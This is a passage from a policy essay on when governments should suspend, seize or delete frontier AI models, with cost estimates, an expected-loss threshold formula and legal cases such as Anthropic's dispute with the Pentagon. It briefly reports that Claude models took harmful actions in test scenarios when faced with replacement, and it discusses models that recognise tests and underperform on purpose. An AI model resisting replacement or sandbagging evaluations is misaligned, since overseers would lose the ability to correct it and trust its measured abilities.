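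Destroying the copies would delay attackers hardly any longer than suspending the model. Once open models have caught up, an attacker would gain nothing from the old weights even if they still existed. The government would have accepted a permanent loss for a few months' protection that it could have had by keeping the model switched off.

### What a few months could achieve

People who favour intervention can reasonably reply that even a short delay could be valuable if defenders use it well. When a model finds a flaw in a common operating system, its maker can write a repair, and computers that install it are permanently safe from that attack. The official who wanted Fable 5 locked down while the government hardened its own systems relied on this idea. Banks, power companies and hospitals could use the delay in the same way.

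Organisations would have to fix flaws faster than they usually do. In March 2017 Microsoft released an update that fixed a serious Windows flaw. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world, and it disrupted many English hospitals because so many machines had not been updated. Industrial equipment can take longer to fix, since a power station cannot always stop to install an update. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

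A few months could still be enough to fix flaws in a short list of critical systems, if officials chose the list beforehand and helped the systems' owners. It would not be enough for every clinic and small business. Defenders would also need the suspended model, or one about as good, to find the flaws, which is a reason to limit access to approved defenders rather than switch the model off for everyone. The June order at first did the opposite, cutting off Mythos 5's selected partners too.

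A delay helps less against biological weapons, because protecting people from a new disease takes longer than updating software. Vaccines against Covid-19 reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast. Governments could use a few months to tighten checks on companies that sell custom DNA, which would make it harder to act on a model's advice, but they could also do that without suspending the model.

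### When the state keeps or deletes the weights

The flaw behind WannaCry also shows the risk of a state holding something dangerous. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw first and kept it secret to use for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, and the WannaCry attackers built it into their software the next month. The agency lost control of the tool despite having more experience of keeping secrets than almost any other organisation.

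Officials who seized a model's weights would also become responsible for protecting them from theft. If they left the developer with a copy, the weights could be stolen from one more place. If they took every copy, thieves and foreign spies would know where to look. The state might protect the weights better than a small company would, but it is much less obvious that an ordinary government department would protect them better than Google or Microsoft.

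The state might also want to use the model. An agency that seized a model because it was good at breaking into computers could use it for that purpose, and a court might never find out. Seizure can therefore replace the risk that criminals misuse the model with the risk that officials do. One safeguard would be for the state to hold the weights in encrypted form, with the key split between the developer, a court and the agency so that none of them could run the model alone.

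Destroying the copies avoids that problem but limits what investigators can learn. They can still read the records of what a model did, but they need the weights to test why it did it. If officials had already deleted the weights, OpenAI could not have rerun the July test under customers' conditions, and an outside expert who doubted the result could not have checked it.

Defenders would also lose the model, which they could have used to find the flaws it would exploit or to train filters that recognise its attacks.

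## What does it cost to take a deployed model away?

Cyber defenders are only a small share of the people who lose access to a model when a government takes it away. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Census Bureau surveys suggest that about one in five US companies used AI in 2026. These figures measure only how widely people use AI in general. There is no reliable public estimate of what people would lose if one model disappeared.

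### What users lose after they switch

The best-known estimate of AI's value to its users comes from the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson. They asked Americans to choose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money, and users wanted $98 on average to give it up. That comes to about $97 billion for 2024 across the roughly 82 million American adults who used it.

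The figure of $98 a month per user is too high for an order against one model, because most users would switch to another. Suppose the government suspends a model with 50 million users for three months. If they had no alternative, the loss at $98 a month would be $14.7 billion. If each would accept $5 a month to use the next-best model instead, the loss would be $750 million. The $5 is invented, and nobody has measured the real gap well. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 remained available in June, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so Fable 5's users lost only the difference in value between Fable 5 and the best model they could still get. An order against every model of similar ability would cost each user more, because they would have to switch to a much weaker one.

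The developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of what it costs to take a deployed model away. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day from all its models, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But when a customer moves to OpenAI, OpenAI gains much of what Anthropic loses. Some of a developer's costs also continue during a suspension. Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. It could use the computing power for its other models, and it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a long suspension of one model, though a start-up that had built its only product on that model might not.

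Italy provides the best natural experiment. In spring 2023 its data protection authority objected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. Their first study, of over 8,000 people, found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. More Italians also used tools that get around blocks. A later study, of more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

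The Italian figures therefore don't support a confident claim that withdrawing a model halves people's output. They also come from a time when programmers mostly asked a chatbot for snippets of code. A company whose agents now write most of its software could lose far more in the first few days.

A few people can also lose much more than the average user. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but many users protested that they had grown attached to the older model, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. By early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. That may still have been several hundred thousand people, and some of them did not see a smarter model as a replacement.

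### Uses that switch badly

A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients' notes knows which kinds of mistakes it makes and roughly how often. If the state took that model away, the hospital would have to repeat the tests on a replacement, because even a model with better benchmark scores may make different mistakes. A company that sells medical software might also need its regulator to approve the change. In the meantime, doctors would have to choose between an untested tool and none, and either could harm patients. A factory that uses a model to help control machinery would have the same problem.

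Agents are hard to replace in the middle of a task. If an agent is moving a company's records from one database to another when its model goes offline, the records may be left split between the two. Another model could take over, but it would need the same permissions and an account of what the first one had done, and it might interpret the same instructions differently. An order could let running tasks finish, as the FAA let planes in the air complete their flights, but that would be unwise if the agents were the danger.

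The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how long an organised replacement can take. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, 2026, and the department's deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activities was September 30, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon therefore gave itself almost seven months to stop using a supplier it considered a security risk, while Fable 5's customers had less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter. The deadline doesn't measure how long the work took, but few civilian organisations have more resources for it than the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Anthropic's models also face disruption and possible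 breaches of their federal contracts.

Supporters of early intervention can reply that delay makes withdrawing a model more disruptive. After three days, hardly anyone had built anything important on Fable 5. If a government waits a year for better evidence, hospitals and power companies may by then depend on the model. This is a good argument for testing models before release, but a weaker one for suspending them on thin evidence, because it applies to every new model in its first week. Officials could reduce the problem by requiring operators of critical services to keep a tested replacement ready, which would also help when a model fails for ordinary reasons.

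### Defenders who lose their tools

Frontier models can make it much cheaper for a company to look for its own security weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65 in early 2026. A real test would cost more, because someone has to set it up and check the results, but many organisations that could never afford a team of professional testers could pay for one. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

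As the open letter against the Fable 5 order argued, a suspension can take the best tools from defenders while attackers keep models nearly as good. Defenders can switch to those models too, but they lose whatever advantage the suspended model gave them.

The government can lose defensive tools too. In October, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a new hearing in its case against the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of what the Pentagon could lose by excluding Anthropic. The officials were taking a side in a lawsuit, but their point is hard to dispute if Mythos finds flaws as well as the government believes.

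Giving approved defenders access, as officials eventually did with Mythos 5, avoids much of this loss. But approved lists tend to favour large, well-known organisations. A small firm that looks after computers for rural clinics may need the tool as much as a big bank does, but officials are less likely to have heard of it.

### When another government controls the switch

Users abroad also have no vote in the country that issues the order. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which include nearly every other country. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. In June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and had no contractual remedy.

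Most of these countries could not realistically build a rival model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. At those rates, a country that could just afford one today would need between 8 and 43 times as much money in three years. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend partial measures: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic machines, keeping open-weight models in reserve, sharing capacity with neighbours, training more specialists and improving basic security.

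The guarantees would have to come from the US government. A promise from Anthropic to a British hospital gives little protection if the Commerce Department can forbid the company to keep it. Running a model in Britain would help only if the British operator held the weights, and even then American officials could block updates.

Woodward and Rogoyski admit that the danger to dependent states is "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. A hospital that hasn't updated its computers has a more urgent problem than losing access to Fable 5. But the danger grows as the models improve and more defensive work relies on them.

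This dependence also hurts the United States, because allies who expect sudden cut-offs have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off. No public figures show how many foreign customers left American models after June.

Allies also benefit when Washington stops a dangerous model, as an American official could point out, because an attack that begins in the United States can easily hit a hospital in London. But that doesn't explain why allies should get no notice. Giving them a few hours' warning, and temporarily exempting named hospitals and security agencies in their countries, would often do little harm unless attackers were already using the model.

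### Investment and candour

Critics of shutdown powers expect them to frighten investors. Anthropic gave this view some support in its stock market prospectus, which warned that restrictions like those of June could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, but the company thought official hostility could also drive away commercial customers and partners, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports. Anthropic claims the Pentagon's designation has already cost it billions of dollars of business, though no court has confirmed that figure.

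One short suspension and a fight with the Pentagon did not stop investors from backing Anthropic, a leading developer. The company raised $81.3 billion on November 19, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). This is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a government destroyed a company's main model, or about smaller developers that could not survive losing theirs.

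The effect on what developers disclose is harder to measure, because outsiders can't count the warnings a company decides not to publish. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but thezvi finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and considerably plays down the danger. Securities law gives companies a reason to mention broad risks to investors, but much less reason to publish an alarming test result in detail.

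The former officials also worry that developers will hesitate to add safeguards if any restriction the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. A government can counter some of these incentives by requiring companies to report incidents, penalizing those that hide them, and protecting employees who report dangers. It would also help if companies knew they would normally get a chance to fix a fault they reported promptly.

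### What deletion adds

A suspension could cause all these losses. Destruction makes them permanent and adds the cost of retraining, which for a frontier model could be hundreds of millions of dollars. Retraining might not restore what users had, because training involves random choices, and the same data and methods can produce a model that behaves somewhat differently. The hospital would have to test the new model from the beginning.

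Investigators would lose evidence, and researchers could no longer compare the model with older or newer ones to find out when a dangerous ability or habit first appeared.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It said that some users value particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones. It also cited safety, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios when faced with replacement. Anthropic hoped that handling retirement more gently would make such behaviour less likely.

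Anthropic's last reason was model welfare, the possibility that an AI system has experiences or interests that matter morally. The company does not claim to know that its models have any. But if they might, deleting one could be an irreversible wrong, while storing the files costs very little. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express, but it did not promise to act on them.

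An order to delete a Claude model would force Anthropic to break this promise. That alone is a weak objection, because a company can't exempt itself from the law by making promises. The welfare argument is also very uncertain, and it hardly applies to suspension, which leaves the weights intact. The usual argument against preservation is that a stored copy can be stolen, but theft matters little if the retired model is no more capable than ones anyone can download.

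### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Officials who can act against a company on security grounds may use that power to punish it for something else. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about military contracts rather than a public shutdown, but it is the best evidence so far of how American courts treat a security claim against an AI developer.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a supply-chain designation, which lets the department keep a supplier out of its contracts, and formally issued it four days later. He made two designations, one under each of two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

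In March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation because she thought the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On August 27 she ruled that it had. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she found that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and a fair procedure, and that the designation exceeded Hegseth's powers under the law he had used. The official justification was a four-page memo that came after two of the three actions it was meant to support. It relied on a claim the government later abandoned, that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". CBS News' *Judge rules Trump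 administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she left the government free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on the second designation, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The majority did not need to find hostile intent because the law before it covers the risk that "any person" will compromise a system, while the law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary." According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer some of the researchers' questions, and to Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. They found that the Pentagon designated the company because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. They also treated the Pentagon's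 failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless error. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). There was no sign of a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under one law but not under the other.

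The cases matter for shutdown powers because the same events produced opposite results under two statutes. If a legislature defines danger loosely, officials can more easily act against a company they dislike, and a judge will find it harder to stop them. Even a company with a good case might not get a ruling before a short suspension ended. Lin issued a temporary order within weeks, but her final judgment took almost six months, and the suspension of Fable 5 lasted only 19 days.

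### Speech and secret criteria

Some critics think the greatest harm is to free speech. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told Judge Lin that the government's actions threatened "to chill speech and debate on a very important issue", according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and therefore puts protected expression at risk. Officials can't lawfully use even an otherwise lawful power to punish a critic, so this objection applies whether or not a model's weights count as speech.

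Others worry about favouritism. The executive order of June 2 stated that it did not authorise a mandatory licensing system for new AI models. Ten days later the government took Fable 5 offline. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it did not get permission for a broad launch until July 8. In early August the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because no developer could ignore what had happened to Anthropic.

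The left-leaning think tank gives hypothetical examples of what secrecy would allow. Officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. They could delay one company's release while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but without published rules, outsiders would struggle to prove it if it did. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered or who had seen it.

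Defenders of government intervention can reply that companies also hold unaccountable power. If the state isn't allowed to withdraw a dangerous model, its developer decides whether everyone else must live with the risk. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, no matter how many other shares the company issues. Someone whose hospital is attacked with the help of a model had no say in choosing those founders. Voters can at least remove a president, and a judge can overrule one, as Lin did.

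This is a good reply to people who would give the state no power at all, but it doesn't justify secret criteria. A developer can withdraw only its own models, while a government can act against every company and reward the ones it likes. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to keep the right to overrule the president. In *Locked Down*, Leicht also thinks the security case for state control is real, but fears that control will end up with the intelligence agencies. He would keep civilian agencies involved and have outside evaluators do much of the testing, so that no single office held all the evidence.

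The rules for issuing an order can be public even if the intelligence behind it is classified. The government could publish the kinds of danger that would lead to an order and the level of proof it needs, while keeping its test questions and its information about attackers secret.

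## How much danger would be enough?

Suspending a model is sure to cause its users some loss, but the catastrophe that officials want to prevent may never happen. One way to judge whether a suspension is worthwhile is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and compare the totals.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe during a given period if the government does nothing, and let H be the harm it would do, in dollars. An action costs C and removes a share e of the risk. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pH. Acting has an expected loss of C + p(1 − e)H, because the cost is certain and some of the risk remains. Acting is therefore better than doing nothing when

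p > C / (eH).

The figures in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula works:

| Action | C | H | e | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day suspension that halves the risk | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| The same suspension when attackers have good substitutes | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.05 | 4% |
| The same suspension against a smaller harm | $2 billion | $100 million | 0.5 | 4,000%, which is impossible |
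| Deleting a copy that is already suspended | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1 | 1% |

If each death counts as a loss of $13 million, close to the figure that US transport officials use, a harm of $1 trillion is equivalent to about 77,000 deaths. No probability of a $100 million harm is high enough to justify the suspension, which would cost 20 times as much as it saved even if the harm were certain and the suspension prevented all of it.

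These thresholds are higher than they look because p covers only 30 days. A steady risk of 0.4% every 30 days adds up to about 5% a year, and 4% adds up to about 39%. The share e should count only harm that the action prevents. If an attacker waits for the model to return, the suspension prevents nothing unless someone uses the time to repair the model or protect the targets.

Suspension also has to be better than milder measures. Suppose that for the same 30 days the developer could limit the model's hacking features to approved defenders, which would cost $200 million and remove 40% of the risk. That would be worthwhile if p exceeded 0.05%. Moving from this limit to a full suspension would cost another $1.8 billion and remove only another 10% of the risk, so p would have to exceed 1.8%. If p were 1%, suspension would be better than doing nothing but worse than limiting the features, so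 officials who compared it only with doing nothing would order a suspension when they shouldn't.

The decision to destroy a model comes later, when it is offline. The 1% in the table is the chance that the stored copy would ever cause the catastrophe, because someone stole it, misused it or put it back into service by mistake. Deletion also has to be a better choice than secure storage. If a vault cost $50 million and removed 90% of that danger, deletion would remove only the last tenth, at an extra cost of nearly $10 billion. To justify that cost, the original chance would have to exceed about 10%.

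Seizing a suspended model makes sense only if the state would guard it better than the developer would. If the state would guard it worse, e is negative, and no value of p can justify the seizure.

The formula can also mislead when officials apply it to one model at a time. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models. Suspending one might remove only 5% of the risk, because attackers would switch to the other four, so p would have to exceed 4% to justify the suspension. Suspending all five might remove 60%. Even if that cost $15 billion, because users would have no good alternative, p would have to exceed only 2.5%.

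### How much an alarm proves

Officials will usually have to infer p from imperfect tests. Suppose that 1% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. A flagged model would therefore have only about an 8% chance of being dangerous.

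If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 45%. A third alarm would raise it to 88%. If the second test finds nothing, the chance falls back to 1%.

Tests are often less independent than they seem. If a government team had merely repeated the prompts that Amazon used on Fable 5, its result would have added little to Amazon's, because both tests would have had the same flaws.

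A model that recognises tests and underperforms on purpose causes the opposite problem. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, a pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 1% to about 0.6%, instead of to 0.1%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) recommends checking for this kind of deception. It also recommends giving testers a version that needs no jailbreak, and letting them improve it with extra tools and training as an attacker might.

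Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within 30 days. Then p is about 0.4% after one alarm, 2.3% after two and 4.4% after three. On the earlier figures, one alarm would barely justify suspending the model rather than doing nothing, and two would justify suspending it rather than limiting its features. If attackers had good substitutes, officials would need three alarms.

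American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. After two alarms, the probability that the model is dangerous would be 45%, so the claim would fail that test even though the expected harm would clearly justify a suspension. Legislators should therefore not require proof that a model is dangerous, let alone that it will cause a catastrophe. They could instead require good evidence that the risk exceeds a stated level, and stronger evidence for irreversible actions.

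Raman and colleagues say that if the range of likely values includes the threshold, the result is too uncertain to settle the matter and researchers should run a larger test. Suppose a government had decided that doubling a novice's chance of success in the laboratory was intolerable. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the best estimate was below that limit but the top of the range was above it, so the government should pay for a larger trial before drawing a conclusion.

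### The value of being able to reverse an order

Suppose officials have one alarm, a second test takes three days, and the cost and the danger build up evenly over the 30 days. Suspending the model for all 30 days, whatever the second test finds, gains about $80 million on average compared with doing nothing. Suspending it for three days, and continuing only after a second alarm, gains about $1.4 billion. The second plan is better because the second test finds nothing five times out of six, and users then get the model back 27 days sooner.

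Most of that gain comes from the test. In this example, the benefit of the three-day suspension barely exceeds the losses it causes, and limiting the hacking features for those days would do better. Suspending the model during testing is much more useful when the harm could come within days, for example because a hostile group is already using a jailbreak.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described the general principle in 1974, using the example of building on wild land. An irreversible choice has an extra drawback when people expect to learn more, because they won't be able to act on what they learn. An official who deletes a model's weights after one alarm will destroy a harmless model 11 times out of 12, and the second test will come too late to save it.

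Leaving a model online can also cause irreversible harm, since nobody can recall a virus or a set of stolen weights. So the principle supports a quick suspension if the danger is urgent, and counts against deletion in almost every case.

Officials may find suspensions hard to end, because people will blame them if they restore a model the week before an attack, but hardly anyone will notice if they keep a harmless model offline for an extra month. That is a good reason for suspensions to expire automatically, as in the Atlantic Council's proposal.

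### Acting before a point of no return

Barnett thinks governments should act before they have clear warnings. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what abilities a model will have. Governments may discover the limit only after passing it. He considers it almost impossible to undo the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and difficult to undo society's dependence on AI. He rates other problems, such as the political influence of AI companies, as reversible.

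The formula supports part of this argument. If suspending a model today would cut the risk by 50%, but suspending it after a leak would cut it by only 5%, waiting for the leak raises the threshold from 0.4% to 4%. An official who expects the weights to leak soon has a reason to act on weaker evidence now.

But if nobody can see the point of no return, nobody can tell how close it is. The same argument applies to every new model, so officials can't use it to decide which one to stop. Barnett mostly uses it to support relatively cheap preparations, such as reporting on capabilities and placing inspectors at AI companies. It is a poor argument for destroying a model, because that is also irreversible.

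Publishing a model's weights is one step that clearly cannot be reversed. Raman and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for models that developers intend to publish, perhaps halfway to a human expert's ability. Officials can wait for better evidence about a hosted model because its developer can still withdraw it, but they may have only one chance to stop an open-weight model.

### Blocking a model after an outside assessment

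Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have a power over AI models like the one the Federal Aviation Administration has over aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the tests found unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse a model's release. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Hendrix (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Amodei published the essay on June 10, 2026, two days before the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5.

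The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would let an agency act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. The agency could also act if the assessment found that the developer's models posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards on. It could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

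The framework lists several ways to limit this power. The agency might have to persuade a court before acting. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could not rely on its own opinion of the risk, and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

These rules would have made the Fable 5 order much harder to issue. The framework bars evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, and Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is a major investor in Anthropic. Officials would have needed another evaluator to find a significant risk while Fable's safeguards were on. They would also have had to explain why they left any equally capable rival alone.

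However, the proposal does not say what probability counts as "significant", which is the hardest number to set. It could be 0.1% or 10%, and two honest evaluators could disagree about the same model. Barring the agency from using its own judgement would also be dangerous if intelligence officers learned of an attack that no evaluator knew about. A better rule would let the agency act on such intelligence for a few days, provided that a judge could see it.

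Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. OpenAI's rival proposal would not let the evaluator block a model, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most of what OpenAI's proposal would need has yet to be built. Anthropic and OpenAI would both be subject to whatever rules Congress adopts, which is a reason to examine their proposals closely.

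Amodei thinks governments may need harsher measures, perhaps soon, if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons. He would not write those measures yet, because in his experience rules made too early tend to target the wrong risks.

### Resilience instead of drastic measures

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should respond to uncertainty by making society more resilient. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think that confining powerful models to a few approved holders would leave society more fragile. They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email filters that catch fraudulent messages.

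Resilience works whichever model an attacker uses, including one he has downloaded. It also raises the threshold for a shutdown. If better backups and emergency plans cut the harm of an attack from $1 trillion to $500 billion, p would have to exceed 0.8% instead of 0.4% to justify the same suspension.

The main difficulty with resilience is how long it takes to build. Anthropic devotes half of its framework to resilience, but warns that disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take years. A hospital can't build them in the week after officials learn that an attacker is using a particular model. This is a reason to start now, and also for the state to have some emergency power in the meantime.

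The balance also depends on the kind of danger. Raman and colleagues suggest setting a firm limit earlier for biology than for hacking, because biological defences take longer to build. I think Narayanan and Kapoor are most persuasive about ordinary cybercrime, where companies can repair their systems and attackers already have many tools. Their argument is weaker for an engineered disease, which could spread before anyone had a vaccine.

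### Numerical limits on risk

Other industries already set numerical limits on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares several of them. US aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For each plant, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between limits like these, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it was worth.

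Regulators' limits on the probability of an accident that would kill 1,000 people range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear limit falls especially fast as the number of deaths grows. It is one in 10 million a year for an accident that kills 100 people and one in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Ten times as many deaths makes the limit 100 times stricter, whereas the threshold formula would make it only ten times stricter. A legislature that shared this aversion to huge accidents could give H extra weight.

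These limits mostly set how safe plants and planes have to be, and operators can usually meet them by adding safety measures. The formula identifies when the danger is great enough to justify the losses from a shutdown, so its threshold of 0.4% in 30 days, or about 5% a year, can be far higher than these limits without being reckless. A model could be too risky for any sensible licence and still not justify an emergency suspension, because its developer could fix it while people kept using it.

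Koessler and colleagues recommend that governments and companies use limits on risk to help decide which AI capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, but not to settle the decision, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They do not propose a numerical limit. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that its risk was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

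Raman and colleagues express most of their thresholds in words. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. They set the threshold at "substantial" help, before it becomes "severe", to leave a margin for error. In some cases, crossing it would lead to closer risk management instead of a halt.

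They also call intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify accepting them. That is a useful warning to companies tempted to risk other people's lives for profit, but it doesn't help an official choose between two options that both leave some risk of catastrophe.

The case against comparing each new model only with its competitors is more convincing. Ten models that each added 0.1 percentage points of risk would all stay under a 0.4% limit, although together they would add about one percentage point. Governments could avoid this by setting a limit for the whole group as well as for each model.

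### When nobody can estimate the probability

The most common objection to this arithmetic is that p is a guess. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and about weaknesses in society.

To improve the guess, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon. But small disagreements about each stage can produce a large disagreement about the whole attack. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 30% chance of completing each, the overall chance is about 0.24%, which is below the 0.4% threshold. If the chance at each stage is 50%, the overall chance is about 3.1%, nearly eight times the threshold.

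Even so, officials can't avoid the choice by refusing to estimate p. If they leave the model online, they are acting as if p were below the threshold. They don't need an exact figure, only good reason to think that p is above or below the threshold. If every reasonable estimate is between 0.001% and 0.1%, a suspension that is justified only above 0.4% is a mistake, however much the experts disagree. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, officials can usually order more tests and impose mild restrictions while they wait. They can also use the formula to decide what else to find out. Learning that attackers have good substitutes for the model can raise the threshold tenfold, which may matter more than another month of arguing about p.

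*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments already prepare for pandemics and terrorism without knowing when they will happen or what form they will take. It recommends that officials plan for threats that are plausible but not certain, decide in advance which events should activate each plan, and practise with regular drills. Plausibility is a good standard for planning, which takes little effort, but it would be a bad standard for shutdowns, because some catastrophe is plausible for almost any powerful model.

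### Tiny chances of extinction

If H is large enough, the formula seems to justify almost anything. Valuing eight billion lives at $13 million each makes human extinction a loss of about $100 quadrillion. A $2 billion suspension that halved the risk would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction in those 30 days exceeded about one in 26 million. Counting future generations would lower the threshold much further. Nobody can rule out a chance that small, so on this view a government hardly needs evidence.

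But nobody can rule out an equally small chance that suspending a model would lead to extinction. Suspending a careful company's model might help a reckless competitor take the lead, or deprive defenders of the tool that would have stopped a worse system. If extinction is at stake, the $2 billion hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether the suspension makes extinction more or less likely overall. Officials can't tell which it does if their only argument is that a danger can't be ruled out.

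Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous outcomes has at least one of three unwelcome results. Some theories tell people to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast. Others let people pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The rest allow that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

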